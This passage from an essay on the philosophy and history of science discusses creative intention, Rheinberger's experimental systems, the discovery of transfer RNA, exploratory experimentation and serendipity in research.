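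This explains how she can steer, but the kicks also have to be reliable. Collingwood thought that an artist who fails to express an emotion has avoided becoming conscious of it, and that the same avoidance keeps him from recognising the failure, which makes a bad artist a bad judge of his own art. But Collingwood also thought that nobody fails all the time, so an artist who says "This line won't do" is comparing it with his memory of what it was like to express himself successfully on other occasions.

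An artist's memory can't guarantee that his verdicts are right, even if he finds it reassuring, and perhaps it shouldn't. If a step were right whenever it felt right, nobody could be mistaken about one, and "right" would mean only "pleasing at the moment". The versions an artist has rejected provide some check on later verdicts. Suppose a painter threw out three versions in March because a heavy horizon spoiled them, and in June she says that a picture with a heavy horizon is just what she had been after. She may have had good reasons for changing her mind, but it is hard to believe that she is describing the aim she had in March. Her claim would be much more credible if the June picture had avoided what she objected to in all three.

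### Was she only trying to make a good painting?

In a 2018 book, Ridley calls actions like the painter's *expressive*. An action is expressive if there is no way to specify its conditions of success, except trivially, before and independently of some attempt to meet them. The philosopher Paul Katsafanas objects that there is a simpler explanation of everything the artist does, which is that she may have had a definite but very general intention from the start. He argues that a novelist intends to write a good novel, not the very novel she ends up with. She tries one thing after another and stops when she is satisfied.

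Murayama agrees that some creative work is like this. In the Japanese version of the video game *OMORI*, a place called Breaven (from "bread" and "heaven") becomes *Pankuchuari* (from *pan*, the Japanese for "bread", and "sanctuary"). It would be odd to say that the translator had intended that word all along, since any equally good pun would have done. The translator knew what would count as success and lacked only the means. Murayama contrasts this with having a word on the tip of one's tongue. When the word finally comes, it is the word the speaker was trying to say, not just one she is pleased with. Until then, her end was unclear as well as her means.

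Ridley thinks the two cases feel different. The translator thinks "Oh, I like that!", and the speaker thinks "Yes, that's what I was after!" Murayama admits that the difference is subtle and may not persuade a critic, so the argument relies instead on whether the means or the end is unclear.

But searching for a word on the tip of the tongue is a poor model for painting. The speaker learned the word long ago, and which word she wanted was settled before she found it, so her search is more like the hunt for the lost keys. A painter has no finished picture stored in her memory. Collingwood would say that she had an emotion before she began, and Townsend had her experience at the bay, but neither is a picture, and several different pictures might do justice to either.

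A better test is which paintings the painter would reject. If she only wants to make a good painting, the first good one should satisfy her. But suppose she finishes a picture, agrees with her friends that it is very good, and sets it aside because it isn't what she is trying to do. She then makes one she considers less accomplished, and stops. Higher standards can't explain this, because she rejected the picture she thought was more accomplished. She must have been aiming at something more particular than a good painting. The translator would have no reason to act this way.

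The objector can make the intention a little less general, and say that perhaps the painter intended all along to make a painting that clarified what had unsettled her at the bay. This would explain why she turned down the better picture, and she could have said it before she started painting. Murayama's defence of Ridley doesn't quite deal with this. On Murayama's reading, a statement of the conditions of success is trivial if it refers to the agent's own intention, as in "I will have succeeded if I paint what I am trying to paint". The painter's statement refers to an experience she had, not to her intention. So it seems she could state a non-trivial condition of success beforehand, in which case her action wouldn't be expressive by Ridley's definition.

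The objector seems to be right that the painter could truly describe success from the beginning, but this does little to support his objection. Her description tells her hardly anything about which picture would do, though she can recognise one that will when she sees it. The person looking for the nephew's favourite toy was in the opposite position, because he had an exact description but couldn't recognise what it described. If a true description of success is enough to give an intention clear content, nearly everyone's intentions have it, including the painter's. Dyck's claim is interesting when clear content means content definite enough to guide her choices, because her intention lacked that at the beginning and she still acted intentionally.

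Neither sense helps with Collingwood's sculptor, who was only playing with the clay. If the little dancing man delights him, he has, like the translator, something he likes but didn't intend. For much of her month, the biologist is more like him than like Townsend, because nothing has unsettled her yet. If she spins the extract and sees a pale layer she doesn't want to throw away, she can't truthfully say it is what she was looking for.

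Her position changes when the extract turns cloudy and this bothers her. She may not have a good question yet, because she doesn't know whether the cloudiness is a fact about the cells, a fault in her method or dirt in the tube, and so doesn't know what kind of answer to look for. But she has a problem in Dyck's sense, and she can work on it. She can warm a second tube more slowly, or start again with clean glass, and notice which makes the trouble easier to describe. By the end of the week she may be able to say what she has been trying to find out. This doesn't explain why the cloudiness bothered her when the froth she had been pouring down the sink every day did not.

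## How laboratory systems produce results nobody planned

The biologist could see her extract turn cloudy only because she had made one and kept it in clear glass. Some historians of science think that materials and routines like hers contribute at least as much to new results as researchers' ideas do. One of them, Hans-Jörg Rheinberger, worked in molecular biology before he turned to its history. His main case is a Boston laboratory whose members spent years grinding up rat liver and found a molecule they hadn't been looking for.

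### Experimental systems

Rheinberger's *Experimental Systems* treats the "experimental system" as the working unit of research. It consists of the materials, instruments and skills that together produce results not known in advance. Rheinberger takes the idea partly from Ludwik Fleck, a Polish immunologist who in 1935 published a study of how researchers had developed a blood test for syphilis. Fleck pointed out that a single experiment proves very little, so experimenters need a system of experiments and controls. He also argued that a fully defined research experiment would be unnecessary, because experimenters could define it completely only if they already knew the outcome.

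Fleck is right about the biologist, who can't say which temperatures or glassware matter until she has found an effect that they influence. But his claim doesn't hold for all research. The chemist can define her test down to the size of the dish and still not know which compounds will pass it.

Rheinberger calls the thing under investigation an "epistemic thing", which *Consistency from the Perspective of an Experimental Systems Approach to the Sciences* (2011) describes as embodying what researchers do not yet exactly know, in a form they can handle. The technical conditions around it, such as instruments and standard procedures, have to behave predictably. Testing and calibrating them probably takes up most of an experimenter's working time. When the biologist's extract turns cloudy, the epistemic thing is whatever is making it cloudy, and the tubes and the centrifuge are technical conditions.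 If she begins to suspect the tubes, they become something to investigate too.

The Belgian biologist Albert Claude worked with a system of this kind. In 1929 he joined a cancer laboratory at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, where Peyton Rous had earlier transferred a tumour from one chicken to another by injecting a cell-free extract. Claude was supposed to show that the agent responsible was not a living thing. A second essay titled *Experimental Systems* (Rheinberger, 1999) recounts that the work had slowed by 1935. Claude then brought in an ultracentrifuge, a machine that spins samples fast enough to make very small particles settle, and within two years he had concentrated the agent about 2,800-fold. But he found that his particles had the same chemical composition as particles from healthy chick embryos. They were an ordinary part of cells, and he named them microsomes.

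Claude had to go on making extracts in much the same way, or he couldn't have told what difference the centrifuge made. He also had to change something, because by 1935 the old procedure was giving him little that was new. Rheinberger generalises from this that a research system has to be stable enough to repeat and loose enough for something unpredictable to happen. He borrows the phrase "measured sloppiness" for this from Max Delbrück, a founder of molecular biology. The phrase is a little misleading for Claude, who introduced the centrifuge deliberately and made a careful comparison.

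Once researchers understand an epistemic thing well enough to rely on it, they can use it as a tool to investigate something else, as other laboratories later did with microsomes. The French molecular biologist François Jacob called a system that keeps leading to new questions in this way a "machine for making the future". Rheinberger thinks a system has degenerated into a testing facility if its users know exactly what it will produce. It may still be useful as a component of somebody else's research. The chemist's dishes are close to a testing facility, and they need to be, because she could learn nothing about her compounds from a test that changed from week to week. She can still discover a new drug with them. So a rigid system can produce an unknown result, provided the result is of a kind its users have prepared for.

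Rheinberger's two requirements let the biologist judge her procedure before she has a question. She should change it if her extract behaves differently every morning for no reason she can find, because then she has nothing to investigate. She should also change it if the extract does the same thing whatever she does to it, since that leaves her no differences to follow up. Meeting both requirements doesn't guarantee that she will find anything worth knowing.

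### The discovery of transfer RNA

Proteins are chains of amino acids. To make one, a cell copies the instructions from DNA into a molecule called messenger RNA, and small molecules called transfer RNAs bring the amino acids to the messenger RNA in the right order. Paul Zamecnik did not know about this process when he began studying protein synthesis at Massachusetts General Hospital in 1945.

Pederson (2011), in *Paul C. Zamecnik*, traces Zamecnik's interest in protein synthesis to a hospital in Cleveland where, as a young doctor, he saw a severely obese patient and wondered why her body was making fat rather than protein. Money for cancer research later supported much of the work on protein synthesis, which is one reason laboratories used rat liver rather than bacteria. Zamecnik intended to find out how living tissue makes protein, but he could not have said what kind of mechanism he expected,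 because biochemists still disagreed about whether cells made proteins by running digestion in reverse.

His group began by putting radioactive amino acids into slices of rat liver and measuring how much radioactivity ended up in the protein. Rheinberger's *A Brief History of Protein Biosynthesis and Ribosome Research* recounts that they then added a chemical that interferes with the way cells store energy in phosphate bonds. The slices stopped taking up amino acids, which suggested that making protein uses this energy. They couldn't learn much more from slices, so they spent 1948 to 1951 getting ground-up liver to add amino acids to protein in a test tube. To rule out the possibility that the amino acids were merely attaching to the ends of finished proteins, they cut up the proteins and found radioactive amino acids inside the chains.

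In 1951 Philip Siekevitz, a member of the group, separated the ground-up liver into fractions with an ordinary laboratory centrifuge. None of the fractions worked alone, but they worked when he recombined them. Two years later, with an ultracentrifuge, the group reduced the system to Claude's microsomes and the liquid left above them, with added ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. According to the notes to Zamecnik's interviews on DNA from the Beginning's *RNA is an intermediary between DNA and protein*, his focus changed around this stage to finding out "what the machinery was like". He could now intend to find the machinery's parts, but could intend to find a particular part only if somebody had already suggested it.

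Fritz Lipmann, a biochemist who worked upstairs from Zamecnik's group, had proposed in 1941 that cells use ATP to prepare certain chemical groups, including those on amino acids, before joining them together. Mahlon Hoagland moved from Lipmann's laboratory to Zamecnik's in 1953 with a technique for detecting such a reaction, and soon found it. The group had thought of the liquid above the microsomes as what was left after spinning, but now regarded it as a set of enzymes that prepared amino acids for use.

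In October 1955 Zamecnik wondered whether his system might be making RNA as well as protein, as other laboratories had been reporting for other systems. To find out, he added a radioactive ingredient of RNA to one tube and, for comparison, a radioactive amino acid to another. In Pederson's account, the second tube was a negative control containing only the liquid, which could not make protein by itself. Zamecnik therefore expected the amino acid to remain unattached, but it became attached to something. Rheinberger describes a mixture that also contained microsomes, so some of the amino acid should have gone into protein, and the surprise was that some of it seemed to be attached to RNA. The two accounts differ on what Zamecnik should have expected, but in both he was asking whether the system made RNA, not whether RNA carried amino acids.

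Zamecnik thought about the result but didn't follow it up until later, when he suggested it to Hoagland. Hoagland and Elizabeth Keller soon found that the amino acid attached to small RNA molecules. The group called these "soluble RNA" because they stayed in the liquid when everything heavier had settled, and thought they were an intermediate step between free amino acids and protein. Hoagland could set out to learn what the amino acid was attached to because he already had the earlier result. Nobody in the laboratory could have set out to find the molecule itself in 1955. Watson (1962) recalled that there was no good evidence at the time that RNA existed free from protein.

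Yet Francis Crick had described it, also in 1955, in an unpublished letter to a small circle of colleagues. He suggested that cells must have "adaptors", each of which would carry one kind of amino acid and fit the matching place on an RNA template. So someone could have set out to find an adaptor, just as someone might have gone looking for the nephew's favourite toy. Zamecnik took little notice of the idea because, as Pederson puts it, he preferred to wait for hard data.

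Crick's idea made soluble RNA important for the genetic code, the rule by which the order of bases in RNA determines the order of amino acids in a protein. Hoagland hoped the molecule would help decipher the code, and he went to Cambridge to work on it with Crick. Brenner, in *Purifying tRNA*, remembers that everyone there was asking, "Could we decode this way?" They couldn't. Zamecnik and Liza Hecht had found that every amino acid attaches to the same three bases at the end of the molecule, so that end was no help. Robert Holley took years to work out the full sequence of a single transfer RNA, and by the time he presented it, others had solved the code another way.

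By 1960 Marvin Lamborg had developed a bacterial version of Zamecnik's system in Zamecnik's laboratory. Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei used a bacterial system of this sort at the National Institutes of Health, where they wanted to make a specific protein in a test tube. They let the extract run until it no longer made protein on its own, then added various RNAs, including an artificial one made only of the base uracil. By changing which amino acid was radioactive, they found that this RNA produced chains of a single amino acid, phenylalanine, which gave them the first word of the genetic code. *The Dependence of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis in E. coli* (Nirenberg and Matthaei, 1961) mentions soluble RNA as one of the things already in the tube, since it had become a technical condition of the experiment.

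Nirenberg and Philip Leder later used transfer RNA more directly. They mixed pieces of RNA three bases long with ribosomes, the particles on which cells build protein, and tested which transfer RNAs bound to them. So transfer RNA did help them read the code, though not by the method Hoagland had planned.

Zamecnik later told the story as though the work had been heading for the genetic code all along. Rheinberger, in *On the Narrative Order of Experimentation*, compares two of his accounts. In a lecture from the late 1950s, Zamecnik kept close to laboratory procedure and talked of "soluble RNA" and of amino acids being "incorporated". In 1979 he said that the group had studied ribosomes since the late 1940s and discovered transfer RNA in the mid-1950s, although they could not have described their work that way at the time. He need not have been dishonest, since he was using the names that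 had become standard by 1979. But the difference between the accounts is a reason to trust laboratory notebooks over memoirs when asking what a researcher intended.

### Varying the conditions

Matthaei and Nirenberg had only twenty amino acids to try, so they could have listed the possible answers beforehand. Researchers can also vary conditions systematically when they have neither a list of answers nor a theory to test. In 1997 two historians and philosophers of science, Friedrich Steinle and Richard Burian, independently called this exploratory experimentation. Steinle's *Entering New Fields* sets out some of its typical guidelines. An experimenter varies many conditions, works out which are indispensable and which only modify the effect, and looks for stable rules. Stating those rules may also require new concepts.

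Steinle has studied the French chemist Charles Dufay, who investigated electricity in the 1730s. People had long known that rubbed amber or glass attracts light objects. Dufay rubbed nearly everything he could find, and found that almost anything except metals, liquids and soft materials would become electric if he warmed and dried it first. He also found that a piece of gold leaf flew towards a rubbed glass tube, touched it, then flew away and kept its distance. He expected any other electrified object to repel the leaf too, but rubbed copal, a kind of resin, attracted it when he held it near the floating leaf.

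Dufay then tested other materials to see which behaved like glass and which like copal. He concluded that there were two kinds of electricity, which he named vitreous and resinous, and that each repelled its own kind and attracted the other. Before this, he could not have asked which kind of electricity wool had, because he had no idea there was more than one. But he could already intend to find out what changed the effect, and he had a method for doing so.

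Burian's case is connected to Zamecnik's work. From the late 1930s, the Belgian embryologist Jean Brachet used stains and an enzyme that digests RNA to locate RNA in different tissues. He found a lot of it wherever cells were making a lot of protein. Neither he nor anyone else had a theory of how RNA could be involved in making protein, but his findings gave biochemists a reason to look for a connection.

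Exploring still requires some beliefs about what might matter. Dufay warmed and dried his materials, but he didn't sort them by price. The biologist can't vary everything in a month, so she has to guess that temperature is more likely to matter than the colour of her coat, but she doesn't need a theory of the extract to do so. Her work is also much easier to tell from pottering if she changes one condition at a time and writes down the result than if she does whatever occurs to her.

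### Goals revised under resistance

Dufay kept his general aim while he learned what to ask. In *The Mangle of Practice* (1995), the sociologist of science Andrew Pickering describes research as an alternation between resistance, when the materials or something else blocks the researcher's aim, and accommodation, when the researcher changes the equipment, the aim itself or even the way she works with other people. He argues that nobody can know in advance what the resistances will be or which accommodation will succeed.

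His main example is Donald Glaser, a physicist at the University of Michigan who invented the bubble chamber in the early 1950s. Glaser wanted to study the newly discovered "strange particles" in cosmic rays, particles that reach the earth from space. Physicists usually did this with cloud chambers, in which a particle leaves a trail of droplets in a gas. Few strange particles turned up, because a gas contains too little matter for many of them to interact with. Glaser looked for something denser, and eventually got particles to leave trails of bubbles in liquid heated above its normal boiling point.

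Glaser could not make his bubble chamber respond to cosmic rays in time. In a cloud chamber, the traces a particle leaves last long enough for a detector to register the particle and then set off the chamber. In a bubble chamber, the traces fade almost at once, so the liquid has to be ready before the particle arrives, and cosmic rays arrive at random. Particle accelerators produce particles on a schedule, so Glaser took his chamber to one, although he had hoped the invention would let him go on working on a small scale, away from the big machines and the large teams that ran them.

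Glaser had a definite aim at every stage. He resembles the woman who made a rockery when she struck rock, and his changing aims fit Dewey's account of ends-in-view. Unlike Dyck's agents, he knew from the start what he wanted, but found that he couldn't have it. Even the resistance he met depended on his aim. The short life of the traces was a serious problem because he wanted to catch cosmic rays, and would hardly have mattered if he had been working with an accelerator.

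A researcher can also drop an aim because something more interesting has turned up. In 1894 the German botanist Carl Correns began to cross varieties of maize and peas, looking for a clear case of xenia, the appearance of the pollinating plant's characteristics in the seed and fruit of the mother plant. Four years later, according to Rheinberger, he had no clear case, but he saw that the characteristics of the original varieties appeared in a ratio of roughly three to one in the second generation of his hybrid peas. He went on crossing plants in the same way, but now to confirm the laws of inheritance that Gregor Mendel had published in the 1860s. Because he had kept careful records, he could also reinterpret his earlier crosses, which had been experiments on heredity although he had not intended them to be.

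### Have these accounts left out theory?

Karl Popper thought the theorist should be in charge. In a passage Rheinberger quotes, he says the theorist puts definite questions to the experimenter, who tries to answer them and to exclude all others. A defender of Popper might say the transfer RNA case supports him. Hoagland found the preparation of amino acids by following up Lipmann's idea, and Zamecnik set up his tubes in 1955 to test a hypothesis about RNA. Crick had predicted the molecule before anyone found it. Fry, in *Crick's Adaptor Hypothesis and the Discovery of Transfer RNA*, calls Crick's hypothesis an exceptional case of a confirmed abstract prediction in biology.

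But Fry also holds that Hoagland and Zamecnik did their experiments "with no guiding theory". That can't be right about Hoagland's earlier work, in which Lipmann guided him, though it is a fairer description of how they found transfer RNA. They had theories, but none that gave them a reason to look for an RNA that carried amino acids. Crick's adaptor hypothesis did give a reason, but he didn't find the RNA because he had no laboratory system in which to look for it. He also expected the adaptor to be much smaller than transfer RNA turned out to be.

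Theory mattered a great deal once the molecule had been found. Crick's hypothesis gave Hoagland a reason to go to Cambridge and gave biologists a reason to think that soluble RNA had something to do with genes. Without the hypothesis, the molecule might have stayed one more intermediate in a biochemical pathway. Rheinberger can accept this. Morange (2022), in *Experimental Systems in the Co-Construction of Scientific Knowledge*, writes that Rheinberger includes theory in his account, in which scientists construct their concepts together with the experimental system. But Morange objects that Rheinberger describes scientists' thinking as too rational and should make more room for the images and metaphors they think with.

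The case counts more against Popper's advice than against the value of theory. If Zamecnik had excluded every question except whether his system made RNA, he would have had no use for radioactivity in the wrong tube. But his plan still helped him because, in Pederson's version, he could tell that the signal was odd only by comparing it with his prediction that the tube would show nothing. A researcher with no expectations would have recorded the same number without seeing that it needed an explanation.

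The case is weaker for the general claim that research works best when nobody directs it towards a known result. Not all research fits Rheinberger's description of its goal, which is to produce results that, by definition, nobody can produce in a goal-directed way. Holley set out to find the sequence of a transfer RNA, and found it after years of work by a large team. He didn't know the sequence beforehand, but he knew exactly what kind of thing it would be. Historians also tend to write about laboratories that found something. For every group like Zamecnik's, there may have been several that kept an equally good system going for ten years and discovered very little.

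### What the researchers still had to decide

Intentions matter in these cases, although Rheinberger's writing can suggest that they hardly do. Stanford University Press summarizes his 1997 book on Zamecnik's laboratory as shifting the perspective from "the actors' minds to their objects of manipulation". He himself describes research as a kind of delegation, in which an experimenter sets up an arrangement and leaves its outcome partly undetermined. But people delegate on purpose, and the researchers in these cases made decisions that their equipment could not make for them.

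Biologists choose the system they work on, and according to Jacob this choice determines which questions they are free to ask and often what type of answer they can get. Zamecnik's choice of rat liver, for example, hid messenger RNA. The RNA in liver microsomes is stable, so people who worked on animal cells took it to be the template for proteins. Researchers who worked on bacteria found short-lived RNAs that didn't fit this picture, and through them discovered messenger RNA. Zamecnik chose rat liver as a good place to study protein synthesis, and he was right about that, though he could not have chosen it for the sake of transfer RNA.

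Zamecnik's group also had to keep the liver system going. Bacterial extracts had a bad reputation in the 1950s because they were hard to control, and the group spent years making sure that the liver system was really producing protein. At a meeting in 1955, the biologist Sol Spiegelman mentioned his experiments on how yeast produces new enzymes. Zamecnik replied that his group would like to study this too, but that it reminded him of a man who wanted to use a new boomerang and couldn't throw his old one away. Bratman and Friedman expect an intention to involve this resistance to changing one's mind, although Zamecnik was committed to a way of working rather than to a result.

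They also had to decide which differences to pursue. Rheinberger compares experimenting to a game with pegs in which driving one in drives another out. To strengthen one signal, researchers usually have to suppress others, without knowing which will matter. Zamecnik could have put the radioactive leucine down to contamination and poured it away, and his plan for the day gave him no reason to do anything else. He didn't pursue it himself at first, but he remembered it and gave it to a colleague with the skills to identify it. From then on, they both had something definite to look for.

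The biologist can make the same kinds of decision before she has a question. She can intend to use a particular extract, to keep it steady enough for a change to show, and to spend some of her time on changes she can't explain. If one of those changes leads to a discovery, she won't have intended that discovery, but it won't have been pure luck either, because she had to pick the right change to spend her time on, which her equipment couldn't do for her.

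## How unsought discoveries are noticed, and whether looser aims produce more of them

In 1897 the German chemist Eduard Buchner was looking for a way to get proteins out of bacteria for use in immunisation when he found that a yeast extract with no whole cells in it still turned sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide. This showed that fermentation doesn't need living cells, and it opened up the field of enzymology. Yaqub (2017), in *Serendipity*, gives it as an example of finding something one wasn't looking for. Buchner's extract was rather like the biologist's, and its fermentation must have looked a lot like the froth she poured down the sink every day, before she began to worry when her extract turned cloudy.

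### Walpole and Merton

The word "serendipity" comes from a letter that the English writer Horace Walpole sent to a friend in 1754. *The Structure of Serendipity* (de Rond and Thietart, 2005) quotes the passage in which Walpole recalls a silly fairy tale about three princes of Serendip, an old name for Sri Lanka. The princes kept finding things they weren't looking for, "by accidents and sagacity". One prince, for example, worked out that a mule blind in its right eye had recently come along the road, because it had eaten the grass only on the left, where it was worse.

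Walpole's version of the tale isn't a very good example, because the prince gains nothing from what he notices. In the fuller tale, the animal is a camel, and the princes meet a driver who has lost it. They describe it so exactly that he accuses them of stealing it, and they have to explain their reasoning to the emperor. What they noticed on the road was of no use until they met the driver.

The American sociologist Robert Merton brought the word "serendipity" into the social sciences in the 1940s. In 1948 he described a common pattern in which a researcher comes across "an unanticipated, anomalous and strategic datum" and uses it to develop a new theory or extend an old one. By "strategic" he meant that the observation bears on a more general theory, so oddness alone is not enough. Merton also thought Walpole was too strict in excluding everything the discoverer was looking for, since an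 accident can help a researcher solve the problem she set out to solve.

De Rond and Thietart go further and define serendipity as the ability to spot which events belong together. The princes did have to reason, but they would have had nothing to reason about if no camel had used the road, so it seems better to keep both of Walpole's ingredients, accident and sagacity.

### Four types and four mechanisms

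Yaqub sorts serendipitous discoveries by whether the researcher was working on a particular problem and which problem the discovery solved. Buchner was working on one problem and solved another, which Yaqub calls Walpolian serendipity. Charles Goodyear had spent ten years trying to make rubber that would withstand changes in temperature when he accidentally let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove. Yaqub names this type after Merton, in which the researcher solves the problem he was working on, but by a route he hadn't planned.

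Other discoverers had no particular problem in mind. In 1879 Constantin Fahlberg was studying the general properties of sugar when he noticed that his hands tasted sweet. He traced the taste to saccharin in a beaker that had boiled over. People already wanted sweeteners, so his discovery solved an existing problem. Yaqub calls this type Bushian, after Vannevar Bush, the engineer who planned American science policy after the Second World War. In 1903 Édouard Benedictus dropped a flask and saw that the broken glass held together, because a liquid had dried to a film on the inside. He made safety glass only later, after hearing about people hurt by flying glass in car accidents. Yaqub calls discoveries like this, where the solution comes before the problem, Stephanian, after the economist Paula Stephan.

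The boundaries between searches with and without a target are blurry, as Yaqub admits. A sugar import company paid for Fahlberg's research, so it was less aimless than it looks. Someone who studied only the day of Goodyear's accident might think he had no target, but the ten years before it show that he did. Whether a search had a target can therefore depend on how much of the search one examines, and on whether one asks the researcher or the funder.

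Yaqub also describes four mechanisms. In one, theory makes a result stand out. Judah Folkman had proposed that tumours need to grow their own blood vessels, so his team had a reason to care when a fungus got into a dish of blood-vessel cells and stopped them growing. In another, the discovery depends on the observer's habits or instruments. A hospital nurse saw that jaundiced babies recovered faster near a sunny window and reported it, presumably because that was part of her job. A third depends on networks. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson could make sense of the background radiation they had picked up only after they contacted other physicists.

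The remaining mechanism is error. Many researchers had exposed bacteria to ultraviolet light and counted the survivors, always under the same lighting. Albert Kelner and Renato Dulbecco were sloppier and only sometimes left their plates by the window. The bacteria's survival rate was quite different in daylight. The biologist Salvador Luria thought somewhat untidy experiments were often useful, as long as the experimenter knew how they were untidy and could trace an odd result back to that.

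Yaqub thinks each mechanism is necessary to some degree and that none is likely to be enough alone. He found no significant association between types and mechanisms (p = 0.28), but he had not verified the stories, so we can conclude very little from this.

The stories came mainly from Merton's papers. Yaqub spent six months in the archive, went through the titles of 513 boxes, selected 38 and made detailed notes on 22. This gave him a database of 118 examples. He later dropped eight that were notable only because several people had made the same discovery independently. He required only that an example be "potentially plausible". Merton had written himself reminders to check many of the stories, but never checked most of them. One of Merton's correspondents sent him a cutting and admitted not knowing what was serendipitous about it.

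A collection like this can show what kinds of accident occur, but not how common they are. People sent Merton stories about accidents that led to discoveries, but not about accidents that led to nothing, and they didn't send a comparable set of planned discoveries. Scientists can also overstate or understate the role of accident. Journal articles usually leave out the disorderly parts of research, and a researcher may fear that an accident will look like less of an achievement. Yaqub compares someone who says afterwards that she had a hunch to a lottery winner who says she always knew she would win.

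### From a surprise to a discovery

*Serendipity in Scientific Research* (Ross, Copeland and Firestein, 2024) gives Jocelyn Bell's discovery of pulsars as a famous example of serendipity. The discovery was slow enough for its stages to be visible. In 1967 Bell was a graduate student at Cambridge, using a new radio telescope to look for quasars, which are very distant and powerful radio sources. A pen recorder drew the signal on many metres of paper a day, which she read by eye.

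Bell soon learned to recognize quasars and ground interference on the chart, which gave her an expectation, though hardly a theory. Then she saw a small patch of scruff that resembled neither. She could easily have ignored it, but she remembered seeing something like it before and went back through the old charts. It had come from the same part of the sky, which gave her a reason not to dismiss it. She ran the paper faster to spread out the scruff and found a regular series of pulses a little over a second apart.

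Her supervisor, Antony Hewish, thought at first that the pulses must be man-made. But their source returned about four minutes earlier each day, as the stars do, which is hard to explain if the pulses came from something man-made on Earth. Bell then found a second source elsewhere in the sky. Astronomers came to accept that pulsars are spinning neutron stars, the very dense remains of exploded stars. Walter Baade and Fritz Zwicky had predicted neutron stars in the 1930s, but Bell wasn't looking for them. Yaqub contrasts this with the Higgs boson, which physicists also predicted long before they found it, but which they were looking for.

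Bell's case suggests why the biologist worried about the cloudiness and not the froth. Her extract had been clear the day before, so the cloudiness was a change. The froth had been there since the first morning, and she had come to expect it. Her own records can show her only what has changed. To be surprised by something that has been there all along, she needs an expectation from somewhere else. Many of Buchner's contemporaries had such an expectation because they believed that only living cells could ferment sugar.

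An established procedure can also remove evidence before anyone can be surprised by it. In the early 1980s Robin Warren, an Australian pathologist, kept seeing bacteria in stomach samples, although specialists thought the stomach was sterile. His colleague Barry Marshall tried for months to grow them. His laboratory threw away any plate with no visible growth after 48 hours, which was sensible for the kind of bacteria he thought he had. Then the plates stayed in the incubator for five days over Easter weekend, and he found the bacteria growing when he returned.

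Scientists who notice something unexpected don't always follow it up. *On Serendipity in Science* (Copeland, 2017) discusses two scientists who noticed, at almost the same time, that their laboratory rabbits' ears had gone floppy after an injection of the enzyme papain. Both were surprised and saw that it was interesting. Lewis Thomas eventually followed it up and discovered what papain does to the cartilage of the ear, while Aaron Kellner went on with other work. Bernard Barber and Renée Fox, who wrote up the case in 1958, attributed this to factors including a shortage of rabbits, assumptions about cartilage, lack of time and a more attractive line of research. Copeland calls Kellner's case "serendipity lost", and adds that such cases are hard to find because people rarely publish accounts of discoveries they missed.

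Copeland concludes that we can call an observation serendipitous only in retrospect, once it has led to something valuable. For example, the psychiatrist John Cade saw that lithium made guinea pigs lethargic, and later that it helped patients with mania. Some historians divide this episode into an accidental discovery followed by a planned one. Copeland objects that the guinea pigs' lethargy wasn't a discovery in psychiatry until the treatment worked.

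On her account, the valuable outcome usually depends on a community as well. The history of penicillin supports this. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould had killed the bacteria around it, but he couldn't purify the substance responsible, and de Rond and Thietart write that he published nothing on it after 1931. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain took it up at Oxford in 1938. Later a laboratory assistant, Mary Hunt, brought in a mouldy melon from a market, and its mould produced far more penicillin than Fleming's. At least seven scientists had seen moulds hold back bacteria before Fleming did, so the observation itself wasn't rare. A French medical student, Ernest Duchesne, had even tested the effect in animals and written a dissertation about it in 1897.

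Copeland describes serendipity as an emergent property that comes from the whole process, not from the first observation alone, and she is tempted to say that nobody could have deduced it even in principle. Her case doesn't seem to need the second claim. Whether a book becomes a bestseller also depends on what other people do after the author finishes it, and people don't find that metaphysically puzzling.

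More seriously, a label available only afterwards can't help researchers decide what to do at the time. The biologist can tell whether the cloudiness departs from what she expected and whether it comes back, even though she can't tell whether it will prove valuable. She can also mention it to other people, as Zamecnik did when he told Hoagland about his stray radioactivity. Copeland advises scientists to publish early, so that people looking for something can find out who has seen signs of it.

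### Surprise as a rule for choosing experiments

Herbert Simon, who had replied to Meno's paradox in the 1970s, later helped write KEKADA, a computer program that redirects its own experiments when a result is surprising. Kulkarni and Simon (1988) described the program in *The Processes of Scientific Discovery*. They modelled it on the work of the biochemist Hans Krebs. In 1931 and 1932, Krebs worked out how the liver makes urea, the compound the body uses to get rid of surplus nitrogen.

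Krebs kept thin slices of liver alive in solution, added one substance after another and measured the urea. When he added ornithine, an amino acid, together with ammonia, the slices made much more urea than he had reason to expect. He set out to explain this and eventually found that the liver doesn't use up the ornithine, which takes part in a cycle of reactions that restores it. The historian Frederic Holmes had reconstructed the work from Krebs's notebooks, so Kulkarni and Simon could compare their program with his reconstruction.

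KEKADA chooses a problem, proposes an experiment and predicts a range for the result. If the result falls outside that range, explaining the surprise becomes the program's next problem; otherwise it carries on. It uses rules of thumb to study the surprising effect, such as changing the conditions to make the effect larger, or testing whether related substances also produce it. On the urea problem, it followed a path broadly like Krebs's.

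This is a modest reply to Meno. At the start, neither Krebs nor the program had a description of the ornithine cycle to check a find against. They had a number that was too high, and it is possible to notice that without knowing the cause.

KEKADA's task was easier than the biologist's, though. Kulkarni and Simon supplied its knowledge of biochemistry and the terms in which it received results, so it never had to determine whether something like froth counted as a result. Krebs also knew from the start that he wanted to explain how the liver makes urea, so his luck was more like Goodyear's than Buchner's.

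The rule works only if surprises are rare enough for a laboratory to pursue each one. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in the early 1990s observing four molecular biology laboratories and recording the meetings where scientists discussed their latest results. By his count, more than half the results were unexpected, so a laboratory that dropped everything for each of them would never finish an experiment.

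Dunbar found that the scientists usually blamed their methods first. They took an odd result more seriously if it came back after they had changed the method, or if several odd results seemed to point the same way. Colleagues at the meetings also pressed them to consider other explanations. The method often is at fault, and checking it is usually easy, though blaming it can look stubborn. Hewish responded to Bell's pulses in much the same way. Dunbar counted surprising results, most of which can hardly have been discoveries, so his count shows how much scientists have to sort through, not how often they find something good.

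### How often research ends up somewhere else

Older studies of serendipity measured different things, and their results vary widely. De Rond and Thietart report that when Joseph Rossman asked 259 inventors in the 1930s whether chance had played any part in their inventing, 75 said yes. A study of 43 cosmic phenomena attributed about half to serendipity. Nearly one in ten of the most-cited scientific papers mention serendipity as a factor, but that figure partly reflects how willing scientists are to use the word.

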